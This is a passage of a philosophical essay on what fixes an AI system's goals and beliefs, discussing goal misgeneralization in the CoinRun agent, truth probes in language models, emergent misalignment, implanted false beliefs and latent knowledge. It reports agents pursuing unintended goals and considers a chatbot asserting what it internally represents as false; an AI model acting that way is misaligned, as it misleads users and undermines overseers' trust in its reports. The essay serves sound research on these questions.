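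Blackburn's objection is a problem for this view if the community's agreement makes an answer right. Heras-Escribano and his colleagues avoid it by denying that norms are based on agreement or any other fact. They hold that when we say a bacterium is searching for sugar, we are making sense of its behaviour, not reporting a fact about it. They therefore also don't need to supply the fact about what someone means that Kripke demands. But their view implies that Sperry's frog, with its rotated eyes, makes no mistake by any norm of its own.

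## Targets set by training in a game-playing agent

Wittgenstein's pupil gave the expected answers until he reached a number for which his rule and his teacher's rule differed. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a similar divergence in an artificial agent. The researchers trained the agent by reinforcement learning, in which a system receives a numerical reward after each action and gradually changes to get more reward. After the agent had learned to reach a coin that always lay in the same place, they produced the divergence by moving the coin.

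### The coin that moved

The agent plays CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which introduced the game, the coin is the only source of reward. A program generates the levels, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few sequences of moves. Langosco and colleagues gave the coin a reward of 10 and, in training, always placed it at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

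They then tested the agent in levels where the coin could be anywhere the character could reach. The agent still handled the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and went on to the right-hand end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent kept its abilities but seemed to pursue something other than what had earned it reward. Getting stuck or dying would have been a failure of ability instead.

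An agent that runs to the right will sometimes hit a coin by accident. The researchers made the coin invisible to estimate how often this happens. Their agent missed visible coins slightly less often than invisible ones, so the coin may have had some influence on it. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of test levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The replication suggests that the trained agent may simply have been better at avoiding monsters and lava, since it didn't seek out the coin and kept running past it.

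When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent became much more likely to go to the coin in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level learned to find coins anywhere. Varying the target's position worked less well in a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Agents trained with the cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner unless the cheese's position had varied over quite a large area.

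### What training preserves

Training can give an agent's states etiological functions only if it preserves something because of that thing's effects. In a neural network, the obvious candidates are combinations of weights, the adjustable numbers that determine the network's output for each input. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that training preserves combinations with the right effects and modifies the others, much as natural selection does with an animal's traits.

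Butlin illustrates this with a method called Q-learning. The system keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total reward it can expect if it takes action a in state s. After each action, it adjusts the estimate in the direction of this error:

R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Here R is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the new state, a′ is the best action available there, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose that γ is 0.9, every estimate starts at 0, and each adjustment removes the whole error. When the character first steps onto the coin, it receives a reward of 10 and the level ends, so the estimate for that step rises to 10. The next time the character takes the step before that one, it receives no reward, but it reaches a state where the best action has an estimate of 10. The estimate for the earlier step therefore rises to 0.9 × 10, or 9. In this way, the estimates for steps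 to the right rise even though only the coin gives a reward.

Langosco and colleagues used a different method, in which the agent has two parts. The critic estimates how valuable each situation is, and the actor learns to choose actions that lead to valuable situations. In both methods, the training signal is only a number, with no description of what earned the reward.

Some philosophers doubt that training is the right kind of process to give anything a function. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, say it is widely accepted that large pre-trained models go through something like learning, but less clear that they go through the relevant kind of selection. Training usually changes one network gradually rather than selecting from a population of networks. Butlin admits that the analogy with natural selection is imperfect, but his account requires only that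 feedback determines which features persist. This seems reasonable, since an animal can learn a useful habit without competing against other animals.

A more pressing problem is that the resulting functions may be too general. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, propose that the function of a configuration of weights in a language model depends on its role in minimising the loss, the measure of error used in training. For an agent trained on CoinRun, the equivalent would be the configuration's role in increasing reward. But every useful part of the agent helped to increase reward, and we want to know whether a particular part did so by responding to the coin, the wall or something else.

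It is hard to answer that by appealing to engineers' intentions. According to *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026), a conference abstract, Hurshman argued in 2024 that the parts of opaque networks have no functions derived from intentions, because engineers lack the necessary beliefs about how those parts work. The abstract argues, against Hurshman, that such parts can still have deployment functions. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) also holds that the components of deep networks perform specific functions, since people design computing systems to compute. But a part could have the function of computing something without having the function of detecting coins. Hurshman's argument, as the abstract reports it, does not apply to functions that come from training, because training can preserve a part that no engineer knows about.

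Butlin also distinguishes the functions of a system's parts from the goals of the whole system. An image classifier trained on labelled pictures has parts with functions, but he thinks it has no goals, because its training doesn't take account of how one output affects the next input. Reinforcement learning does, so a system can learn to do something now because it leads to reward later. Butlin thinks only systems that have learned this way have goals. They keep their goals when engineers stop the training, as Langosco and colleagues did before the test.

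Suppose engineers record everything the CoinRun agent does and train a second network to imitate it from labelled examples. The imitator will run past the coin just as the original does, but on Butlin's account it has no goal, so it cannot be pursuing the wrong one. Butlin accepts this surprising consequence, just as he accepts that a newly formed Swampman would not yet be an agent.

### Three descriptions of one goal

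If the CoinRun agent has a goal, that goal might be the coin, the right-hand end of the level, or whatever earned reward. In training, achieving any one of these meant achieving the others. The table lists several facts, the goal each would favour, and whether running past the coin would then be a mistake. The verdicts come from applying each fact, not from Langosco and colleagues.

| Fact | Goal it favours | Is running past the coin a mistake? |
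|---|---|---|
| The reward rule | the coin, or reward itself | yes |
| The correlations in training | none over the others | unsettled |
| The designers' intention | the coin | yes |
| The critic's value estimates | being at the end wall | no |
| The actor's behaviour in new levels | moving right | no |

The correlations, like the toad's evolutionary history, fit more than one account of what is represented. The reward rule seems more promising because it is code that anyone can read, whereas natural selection has no written rule. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) suggests how the reward rule might decide between the accounts. It argues that a language model's training selects against an output only for faults that the feedback registers. In CoinRun, the feedback registered contact with the coin, so that contact, not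 arrival at the right-hand end, caused the reward.

Suppose two programmers write different versions of the game. Anna's version gives a reward of 10 when the character touches the coin. Ben's gives the same reward when the character reaches the spot beside the end wall, where the coin lies in every training level. If both agents start with the same random weights and train on the same levels, they will receive the same rewards at the same moments and end up with identical weights. If somebody then moves the coin, both agents will run past it. If the reward rule sets the target, only Anna's agent has made a mistake.

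Someone who believes in selected functions could accept this result, just as Dennett accepts that the coin detector's errors change when it moves to Panama. Whatever anyone thinks about it, touching the coin caused the reward in one agent's training, and reaching a certain place caused it in the other's. But this difference explains nothing about how either agent behaves now.

We also cannot tell from the reward rule whether the agent's goal was the coin or reward itself. If Anna later changed her code to give reward for gems instead, an agent whose goal was reward would be supposed to collect gems, whereas one whose goal was the coin would not.

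The designers' intention seems the simplest fact to use, but the game and the experiment had different purposes. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* describes the goal of each level as collecting the coin at its end, and Langosco and colleagues call the coin the intended objective. But they designed their experiments to demonstrate goal misgeneralization, so an agent that ran past the coin did what they wanted to show. We can still say that the agent was supposed to get the coin, just as a car in a crash test was made to carry passengers safely, but then we have to explain why the game's purpose matters more than the experiment's.

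Sometimes neither the rule nor the intention covers the new case. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. In the 102 trials where the agent could reach the gem without crossing the line, it went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. The reward rule covered only yellow lines, and the test had none. The researchers say that this counts as goal misgeneralization if the agent was meant to collect lines and not gems. They could decide now which one it was meant to collect, but as with "glug", their decision would not show which goal the training had given the agent.

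The agent's own value estimates don't settle what its goal is either. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference. That suggests the end wall is the goal. But when the researchers made the wall permeable, the actor ran through it and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, even though the critic had given its highest value to the position just before the wall.

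Either the critic, which guided the CoinRun agent's learning, or the actor, which produces its behaviour, could count as the agent's standard, and the two favour different goals. To say that the agent's own standards set its target, we would need a reason to choose between them. This problem differs from the one in Kripke's argument, where a single standard fitted several rules.

### Failed goals and false beliefs

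A belief is correct if things are as it represents them, whereas a goal is achieved if things come to be as it specifies. If the walker goes out to feed a horse and finds only a cow, her belief that there was a horse was false, but her goal was merely unfulfilled. So an agent that fails to get a coin has not necessarily misrepresented anything.

The experiment with the permeable wall counts against explaining the agent's behavior by a false belief instead of an unusual goal. If the agent's goal were the coin and it falsely represented the coin as being at the right-hand end, it should stop at the wall, where it expects the coin to be, or turn back after passing through.

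The critic is a better candidate for something with a false belief. It was trained to estimate how much reward was still to come, so its target is fairly clear. When it gives a high value to an end wall with no coin beside it, it predicts a reward that will not arrive. That prediction would be wrong even if the agent's goal were simply to move right.

An agent with an unintended goal can also make mistakes in pursuing it. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. When they then put it in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach keys it had already collected, which were displayed in its inventory. If its goal was to collect keys, it apparently mistook those pictures for keys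 it could still pick up. But if its goal was to touch anything that looked like a key, it represented the pictures correctly and was unable to reach them.

The CoinRun agent cannot detect that it has missed the coin. Its network passes information in only one direction and chooses each action from what is on the screen, so once the coin is out of view, the agent has no record of it. The missing reward cannot correct the agent either, because its weights no longer change. On Bickhard's view, something counts as an error only if the system can detect it, so the agent makes no error when it runs past the coin.

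Further training with moved coins would change the agent's behaviour. We could say that the agent was learning to pursue the coin more effectively, or that training was replacing its old goal with a new one. The changes in the weights would be the same on either description. Peter Schulte suggested the same alternative about Bergman's frog.

On Butlin's account, the agent has a standard to meet even when it cannot learn. Training selected its outputs for their contribution to greater reward, so an output that misses the reward falls short. But something that explains how a goal arose need not be part of the goal. A child may begin to practise the piano because her parents praise her, then come to love the music and play when nobody is listening. Her parents' praise explains why she plays, but she is not making a mistake when she plays without it. Butlin wants to distinguish agents from other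 things, and he says his account is not meant to describe having a goal in mind. Exactly which goal an agent has may not matter for drawing that distinction.

We can therefore reasonably say that running right had the function of reaching the coin, and that it fails to do this when the coin is elsewhere. This doesn't show that the coin was ever the agent's goal.

### What the agent will do next

Someone who wants to use the agent in new levels mainly needs to know how it will behave, and "it moves right" is a much better description for this than "it collects coins", whatever the agent was supposed to do. Langosco and colleagues define the agent's behavioural objective as the reward it appears to optimise, a definition closely similar to Dennett's interpretivism.

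They also propose a way to test whether an agent is pursuing any goal at all. If τ is the path the agent takes, they calculate

p(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R)

where R is a possible reward, p(τ | R) is the probability that an agent pursuing R would take that path, and η(R) is how plausible R was beforehand. They compare the result with a similar sum for systems that follow fixed patterns without pursuing anything. In a small grid, an agent that headed for the place where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, the same as one that could find the goal wherever it was. An agent that got stuck when it started from a new place scored only 0.07.

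Every possible goal in this calculation was a particular square on the grid, so we cannot tell from the result whether an agent was pursuing an object or a location. The researchers acknowledge that it is generally hard to choose a useful set of possible goals and their starting probabilities, and that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

More experiments can distinguish goals that lead to different behaviour, as the permeable wall distinguished moving right from moving to the wall. Other differences never affect behaviour. If two agents cared only about coins, they would act alike even if one valued each coin at 20 points and the other at 10. That difference is harmless, because both agents would be pursuing coins.

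Looking inside an agent could improve the predictions. Langosco and colleagues measured which parts of the image most affected the critic's estimate, and found that the end wall mattered at least as much as the coin. But Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, warn that the disjunction problem arises for networks too, and report a mathematical result that larger models have more chance correlations. They recommend finding out how the rest of the network uses each state. This would help us predict what Anna's and Ben's agents will do, but since their weights are identical, it could not show that only one of them was supposed to reach the coin.

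## What a language model's internal sign of truth is about

The CoinRun agent's goal was unclear because the coin, the end wall and the reward always went together in training. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise a similar question about belief. A language model first learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Its developers then train it further, partly on people's ratings of its answers. Researchers have found patterns of activity in these models that differ between true and false statements, and often describe these patterns as representing truth. But true statements also tend to be statements that people believe, write down and approve of.

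### How a truth probe works

As a language model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a small separate classifier that tries to tell from these numbers alone whether the sentence is true. The usual kind calculates

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, and b is a constant. To find w · h, we multiply each activation by its weight and add up the results. The output, p, is the probability that the sentence is true. If we think of h as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, w is a direction in that space, and p rises as the point moves in that direction. Researchers call this a truth direction.

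Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, trained their probes on 800 true and 800 false statements. They used the activations at the end of each statement. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) explains that by then the network has been able to gather information from the whole sentence. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the true statements and low for the false ones. Researchers then test the probe on new statements. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) uses a simpler method, which finds a direction by averaging over fifty labelled examples.

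A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about truth, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate the problem in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* with Othello-GPT, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could tell from its activations whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. But a powerful enough probe might have computed the board itself from a list of moves stored in the activations. To rule this out, researchers altered the activations so that a probe would give a different colour for one square. The network's predicted moves changed to fit the altered board, so it was using the information.

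The same kind of test works for truth. Sturgeon and colleagues report that in 2023 Li and colleagues shifted a model's activations along a truth direction, which made its answers more truthful. This is good evidence that the direction affects what the model does. But Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point out that a state can carry information and affect behaviour without being capable of error.

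*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) criticizes researchers' use of the word "feature" for both a part of a network and what that part represents. The name "truth direction" makes this distinction easy to overlook, because it labels a vehicle (the part that does the representing) by the content it is assumed to have.

### From the first probes to recent results

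One of the first methods, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, looked for a direction that gave opposite values to a statement and its negation, so nobody had to label statements as true or false. But a direction can pass this test without tracking truth. If we reverse every value, so that true statements count as false and false ones as true, each statement still has the opposite value to its negation. The opinions of any consistent person would also pass. Similarly, in the network with 112 labellings, checking how the states related to one another did not determine what they were about.

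Other researchers trained probes on labelled statements. Millière and Buckner report that when Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negations of the training statements, the probes did worse than chance. The probes might have learned to recognise something like a simple, positive sentence of the kind found on Wikipedia. Such a probe would give "Paris is the capital of France" a high score and "Rome is not the capital of France" a low one, though both are true. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), Marks and Tegmark also concluded that the probes might be identifying something that merely correlated with truth in their training data.

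Marks and Tegmark later found directions that worked across a wider range of statements, including negated ones. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) rechecked their results by measuring how well a classifier could do from the wording of the statements alone. On most of their datasets, the classifier did little better than chance, so the probes had detected more than wording.

The results were worse when a probe was trained on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another. It was right 7 per cent of the time on a model with 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and 55 per cent of the time on one with 70 billion. The classifier that used only wording got every statement wrong, but guessing would be right about half the time. The probe on the smaller model had presumably learned something like "the first number is bigger", which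 makes a "larger than" statement true and a "smaller than" statement false. The probe on the larger model did not show this reversal, but it was barely more accurate than guessing.

Sturgeon and colleagues tested whether the state that a probe finds depends on the character the model is playing. They had a 70-billion-parameter model play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin, and gave it false statements that the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves. They scaled the probe's scores so that known falsehoods averaged 0 and known truths averaged 1. They also tested whether the model would defend the false claims when challenged and reason from them when answering questions.

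| Further training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of in-character answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | 0.124 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of harmful examples makes a model behave badly much more widely. The falsehoods in that row are different and include denials of historical atrocities, so the rows are not exactly comparable. In the first row, the trained model identified itself as the character 98 per cent of the time, yet its probe scores for the character's false beliefs hardly moved. This counts against the idea that the state simply represents what the current speaker would assert.

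The character did have some influence. False claims a character would have believed kept higher scores than false claims on the same topics that the character would have rejected. After training on in-character answers, the claims the characters would have believed scored 0.43 on average. The training had added only 0.05, so these claims presumably scored well above ordinary falsehoods beforehand. The state may be sensitive to how many people have asserted a claim, or the probe may just be less reliable on unusual sentences.

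Emergent misalignment also changed the truth direction itself. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions was about 0.58, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Retraining the probe did not create the rise in scores, because the original probe showed an equal or larger rise. Both directions separated the statements that the researchers had labelled true from those they had labelled false. But we cannot assume that the two directions have the same content just because researchers found them using the same labels.

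Results are mixed for falsehoods that researchers deliberately train into a model. In one part of *Believe It or Not* (2025), probes identify most of the implanted claims as false. In another, the model's internal representations of implanted claims look more like those of known truths than known falsehoods. Whether a model has really accepted a claim may therefore depend on how we test for it.

### Four things the state could be tracking

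There are at least four candidates for what the state is supposed to represent:

- whether the statement is true
- whether people commonly believe it
- whether the author of such a text would assert it
- whether human raters would reward it

Experiments can largely separate these candidates. Role-play separates truth from what a particular author would assert, as in the study of historical characters. Researchers could separate truth from common belief by using popular misconceptions and little-known facts. The study of historical characters does not do this, because the claims it counts as true are ones that educated people now accept.

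A better test might use a small model trained on artificial text whose writers all share a mistaken belief, but which also includes measurements from which a careful reader could work out the truth. If the state matched the measurements rather than the writers' belief, it would not be tracking common belief in that artificial world. To test the influence of raters, researchers could train two copies of one model, rewarding accurate answers in one and popular answers in the other, and then compare the states.

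Suppose researchers did all of this and found that the state followed the truth except for a handful of popular misconceptions. The disjunction problem would arise again. We could say that the state represents truth and is wrong about the misconceptions, or that it correctly represents what well-informed people tend to assert, including what they get wrong. Further experiments would make the list of exceptions more accurate, but they would not show whether the exceptions are mistakes.

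Calling the state a belief does not settle what it is about. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) suggests that probes detect what a model believes and not what is true, because their scores predict when a model will take back an answer. That is useful evidence about what the state does. But beliefs are supposed to be true, so calling the state a belief assumes that its target is truth and that any mismatch with the truth is an error. We would need an independent reason to think that it is a belief and not a record of what people say. Herrmann and Levinstein's tests for belief, as Millière and Buckner summarise them, have a similar limitation. They require a state to be accurate, consistent, detectable by the same method across topics, and used by the model. The accuracy requirement assumes that the state should match the truth.

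*Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) deals with this by choosing a target before assessing the evidence. It examines how well systems achieve "truth-relevant representational success". This is a sensible way to organise research because we can measure how often a model gets things right regardless of what its states are about. But what researchers choose to measure does not determine what the model's states are supposed to represent.

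### One false answer

To compare the facts that might settle the question, suppose a company offers a chatbot for answering factual questions. A user asks whether the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the chatbot says it is. The claim is false, but many people have repeated it. Suppose also that a truth probe gives the claim a high score, and altering the activations to lower that score makes the chatbot answer correctly.

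Millière and Buckner recommend this kind of test for tracing a mistake to an internal state, but only once we have a theory of what the state should represent. Their example is a model that uses a plural verb with a singular subject. If a probe finds "plural" in the activations, and changing this to "singular" corrects the verb, the model probably misrepresented the subject. In the Great Wall example, the same test shows that the state caused the false answer, but not whether the state was also false. The table gives illustrative verdicts on the Great Wall example based on four kinds of fact.

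| Fact | Does the internal state misrepresent anything? |
|---|---|
| Training | Yes, if training kept the state for tracking truth. No, if it kept the state for tracking what people write. |
| Use | Yes, if its job in a factual chatbot is to track truth. |
| Interpretation | Yes, if the best interpretation gives the model a stable false belief. |
| Links to a language community | These make the sentence false but do not settle what the state represents. |

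The user gets a false answer in every case. Where the internal state does not misrepresent anything, the model has only failed its user.

### What training selected

Some philosophers doubt that a model trained only on text could represent the Great Wall at all. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad argued that nobody could learn what words mean from a dictionary alone, because each definition would only lead to more words. In a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, a highly intelligent octopus taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages that two islanders send each other. Bender and Koller think the octopus will not understand when one islander describes a newly invented catapult, because it has never encountered the things the islanders talk about.

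Goldstein and Levinstein have no firm view about the octopus, but they do not think a lack of direct contact prevents representation. Cats affect language models indirectly, because they cause people to write about cats and this writing affects the models. A system may even represent something that has no effect on it. A falling barometer represents a coming storm, although neither causes the other; a drop in air pressure causes both. An intelligent enough octopus could also form hypotheses about what had produced the messages, as scientists do about things they cannot observe.

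Coelho Mollo and Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, make a similar point about people, who learn about quarks and ancient cities through books and other people's reports. But besides a causal chain, they require that a state survived selection or learning because the information it carried helped the system. They think training on ratings can meet this requirement. If developers reward factual accuracy, a model keeps the states that help it give true answers, and whether an answer is true depends on the world. On this account, the state behind the answer about the Great Wall misrepresents the Wall.

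Training to predict text seems to favour a different verdict. Because many people write that the Wall is visible from the Moon, a state that marked the claim as true might have helped the model predict their sentences. If training kept the state for that reason, the state performed its function correctly, and the only failure was the chatbot's failure to serve its user. Goldstein and Levinstein answer a related objection by replying that a model might represent the world as a means of predicting text. This is plausible for subjects on which most writers are accurate, but less so for popular misconceptions, because a model that tracked only the truth would be worse at predicting what people who repeat them write. Coelho Mollo and Millière are also cautious about prediction, which they think may be enough by itself in some cases, most plausibly in formal settings such as board games, where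 a model can predict legal moves by keeping track of the board.

Ratings do not clearly favour truth either. As in CoinRun, training responds only to what is rewarded, which here is whatever raters approve of. If the raters checked facts carefully, approval and truth nearly always went together, and either can explain why the state survived. If some of them believed the myth about the Wall, they may have rewarded the answer we now want to call an error. The developers might reply that they told raters to reward true answers, but then they are relying on their own intention, rather than the training, to determine what the state is about.

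An account based on training also risks tying a state's content to a task that no longer matters. Suppose the state formed while the model was learning to predict text, and later training did not change it. On this account, the state would still represent what people write, even though a company now relies on it to answer factual questions. A defender could reply that later training gave the state a new function by preserving it for a new reason, but would then have to say how much of this training is enough to change the content. Dretske faced the same difficulty in saying when learning ends.

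Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's contents are "alien" and do not match human concepts. If so, the state might represent something we have no word for, rather than any of the four candidates. They also ask which part of a system has the content. Many chatbots can now search the web. If ours had copied its answer from a web page, the underlying model might have correctly represented what was written on the page, even though the chatbot as a whole gave a wrong answer about the Wall.

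Wojciech Kryszak, a reader of their summary, objected that engineers also adjust ordinary control devices until they behave successfully. He argued that people judge what counts as success in both cases. If so, it may be better to look directly at what people want the system to do.

### What people use the model for

*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* proposes doing this with deployment functions. A chatbot has the function of answering factual questions if people use it for that, even if its developers trained it to do something else. Its parts get their functions from what they contribute to the chatbot's function.

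These parts can have functions even if nobody knows they exist. The abstract gives the example of ancient Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fracture. The Romans wanted durable concrete but didn't know about these structures. According to the abstract, forming them was still the minerals' function, because this was how they served the Romans' purpose. Likewise, an engineer who has never looked inside a chatbot can give its states functions by wanting it to answer questions correctly.

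The abstract sets three conditions for an account of functions in AI systems. The account should explain how a part can malfunction and not merely have an unusual effect, allow for misrepresentation, and fit what researchers want to explain. Functions that come from training can meet the first two conditions, but the abstract argues that they do worse on the third. Researchers mostly want to predict and fix failures in systems that people are using now, and a part's current role is more relevant to that than the reason training preserved it.

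This seems right about what researchers want, but the example of concrete makes identifying a part's function look easier than it is. We know how the minerals made the concrete durable. But the chatbot's state might help it answer correctly by tracking the truth, or by tracking what well-informed people say, which is usually true. In the second case, the state serves its function even when the answer is wrong. Suppose an assistant hired to answer factual questions looks everything up in an encyclopaedia. If an entry contains a mistake, the assistant's notes may record the entry correctly, even though the employer gets a false answer.

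A defender could reply that tracking what people say is useful only because what they say is usually true, so truth explains the chatbot's success more directly. Shea argued in the same way that a toad's state represents food and not wormlike things. But this reply has the same difficulty as Shea's argument. True answers are useful only when they help the user, so we would have to explain why the explanation should stop at truth rather than at helping the user.

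Another problem is that content changes with the user, as it did when the coin detector moved to Panama. Suppose a novelist uses the same model to write dialogue for a character who believes popular myths. The model produces the same sentence about the Great Wall, with the same internal state. Its job is now to help write what the character would say, so nothing has gone wrong. If the novelist and the first user type their questions at the same moment, two copies of the same state may have different contents even though their immediate effects are the same. Dretske's objection to borrowed content therefore applies here too.

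Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, suggests a way to limit these changes, though he discusses whole models as tools, not their internal states. If someone uses a map of Lisbon to get around Brussels, they are misusing the map, and it does not come to represent Brussels. Ruyant therefore prefers the view that norms of appropriate use, not each user's intentions, determine what a model represents. That would stop a single eccentric user from changing the content of the chatbot's states. It does not settle the novelist's case, because companies often offer one model for both answering questions and writing fiction, and both uses are appropriate. Ruyant concludes that language models represent "appropriate" pieces of language, a class that their makers construct. On that view, whether the answer about the Wall is a misrepresentation depends on what the makers count as appropriate.

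### What the best interpretation says

Someone who objects to making content depend on the user might ask what the model itself believes. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) calls for research that explains AI systems in terms of their attitudes to propositions, such as beliefs, goals and degrees of confidence. Knowing which concepts are active in a model does not establish which proposition it is representing or what its attitude to that proposition is. If the concepts of killing and of humans are both active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. If the concepts of the Great Wall and the Moon are active, they could be part of a belief that the wall is visible from the Moon, a supposition that it is, or a line in a story.

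Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", in which a second system would record an AI system's attitudes. For a model playing chess, it might record that the model has the goal of winning and is 80 per cent confident that a certain move will achieve this. He compares the task to Lewis's problem of working out what a person, Karl, believes from the physical facts about him. For an AI system, researchers start from its weights, activations, history and relevant facts about its surroundings. They can know the facts about its workings almost completely, which nobody can do for a human brain.

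Truth probes could supply only part of such a record. Chalmers points out that researchers need to know which statements are true to train one, which is easy for an Othello board but difficult for many questions about the real world. It is also unclear how to extend the method from beliefs to goals. Millière and Buckner describe an argument by Keeling and Street that the existing methods of measuring a model's confidence are all unreliable. A model's reported confidence can vary by chance, the consistency of its repeated answers depends on settings a user can change, and the probability of a string of words is not the same as confidence in what the words mean.

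Chalmers proposes that if a model keeps giving the same wrong answer, this suggests that it has a false belief. If its answer depends on how someone phrases the question, he thinks it probably has no stable belief on the subject. So if the chatbot gave the same wrong answer about the Wall in many conversations, we would have some reason to say that it misrepresents the Wall. If it changed its answer whenever a user sounded doubtful, we might say only that it was unreliable.

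If the chatbot represented the claim as false but told the user it was true, its internal state would be correct and its answer would be dishonest. But someone can also say something untrue and still be honest. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a referee who has all the information he needs but whose paranoia keeps him from knowing the truth. In our example, the high probe score suggests an honest mistake, but only if the state the probe finds is a belief about the Wall.

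On a rival interpretation, the model correctly represents that people say the Wall is visible, and tends to repeat what people say. We could test this by asking whether an astronaut on the Moon could photograph the Wall without a special lens, or whether the claim that it is visible is a myth. A model that believed the claim should use it to answer the first question, and should deny that it is a myth. These questions are like the ones Sturgeon and colleagues used to see whether a model would reason from a false claim. But a model that repeated what people say might have learned how someone who believed the claim would answer each question. If both interpretations fit everything the model does, on Dennett's view there is no fact about whether the model made a mistake.

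Chalmers proposes a research programme that leaves open what gives a state its content, so he is not committed to that conclusion. He observes that most theories appeal to the information a state carries, to how the system uses it, or to both. We would therefore need the right theory of content to produce a complete thought log, and could not use the log to find out which theory was right.

He also avoids the question of whether AI systems have minds by using a broader notion of attitude, on which even a thermostat can represent that the temperature is 60 degrees. This still leaves open what the target of the representation is. If the room is at 70 degrees, the thermostat is wrong only if it is supposed to represent the temperature of the room, and not just that of its own sensor.

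### What the words refer to

Chalmers finds it tricky to say whether a language model's attitudes are mainly about words or about the world. He thinks representing the world is easier for a model because it uses a natural language and arguably inherits the meanings of that language's words. Millière and Buckner describe a view of this kind that Mandelkern and Linzen defended. It relies on a theory developed by Kripke and the philosopher Hilary Putnam, in which someone names a thing and other people pass the name on. A person at the end of this chain can use the name to refer to the thing even if she knows little about it and many of her beliefs about it are false. If language models belong to our linguistic community in the right way, their words can refer to things too.

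On this view, the chatbot's words "the Great Wall of China" refer to the Wall because they come from people who used them to talk about it. The chatbot's answer is therefore false whether its internal state tracks truth, common belief or raters' approval. This is simpler than the other accounts because we do not have to look inside the model.

The main objection is that Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name for the same thing as the person she learned it from, and it is unclear whether a language model can intend anything. Koch replies that a model's design can play the same role, since developers build models to continue existing patterns of use. Pepp thinks that no intention is needed, because people can pass on a name by mechanically repeating it. Lederman and Mahowald compare models to other cultural technologies, whose output has meaning because it derives from what people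 wrote. But they acknowledge that models can apparently introduce new names, for example for parts of a picture they have just made out of keyboard characters, and that these names cannot have inherited their reference. They suggest that we may then have to credit the models with intentions, if that best explains the models' behaviour. Inherited reference would then depend partly on interpretation after all.

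Even where this approach works without that help, it explains little about internal states. A library may have a book containing the sentence "The Great Wall is visible from the Moon." The sentence is about the Wall and is false, but the library has not made a mistake about the Wall. If the chatbot's output has meaning in the same way, its answer can be false even though nothing inside the chatbot misrepresents anything. Likewise, a character's line in the novelist's dialogue can be false without any error by the model or the novelist.

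The internal states that produce words may take on the reference of those words, which would make the state behind the answer about the Great Wall and not just about the words "Great Wall". We still couldn't tell from this whether the state represents that the Wall is visible from the Moon or that people say it is, because both claims are about the Wall.
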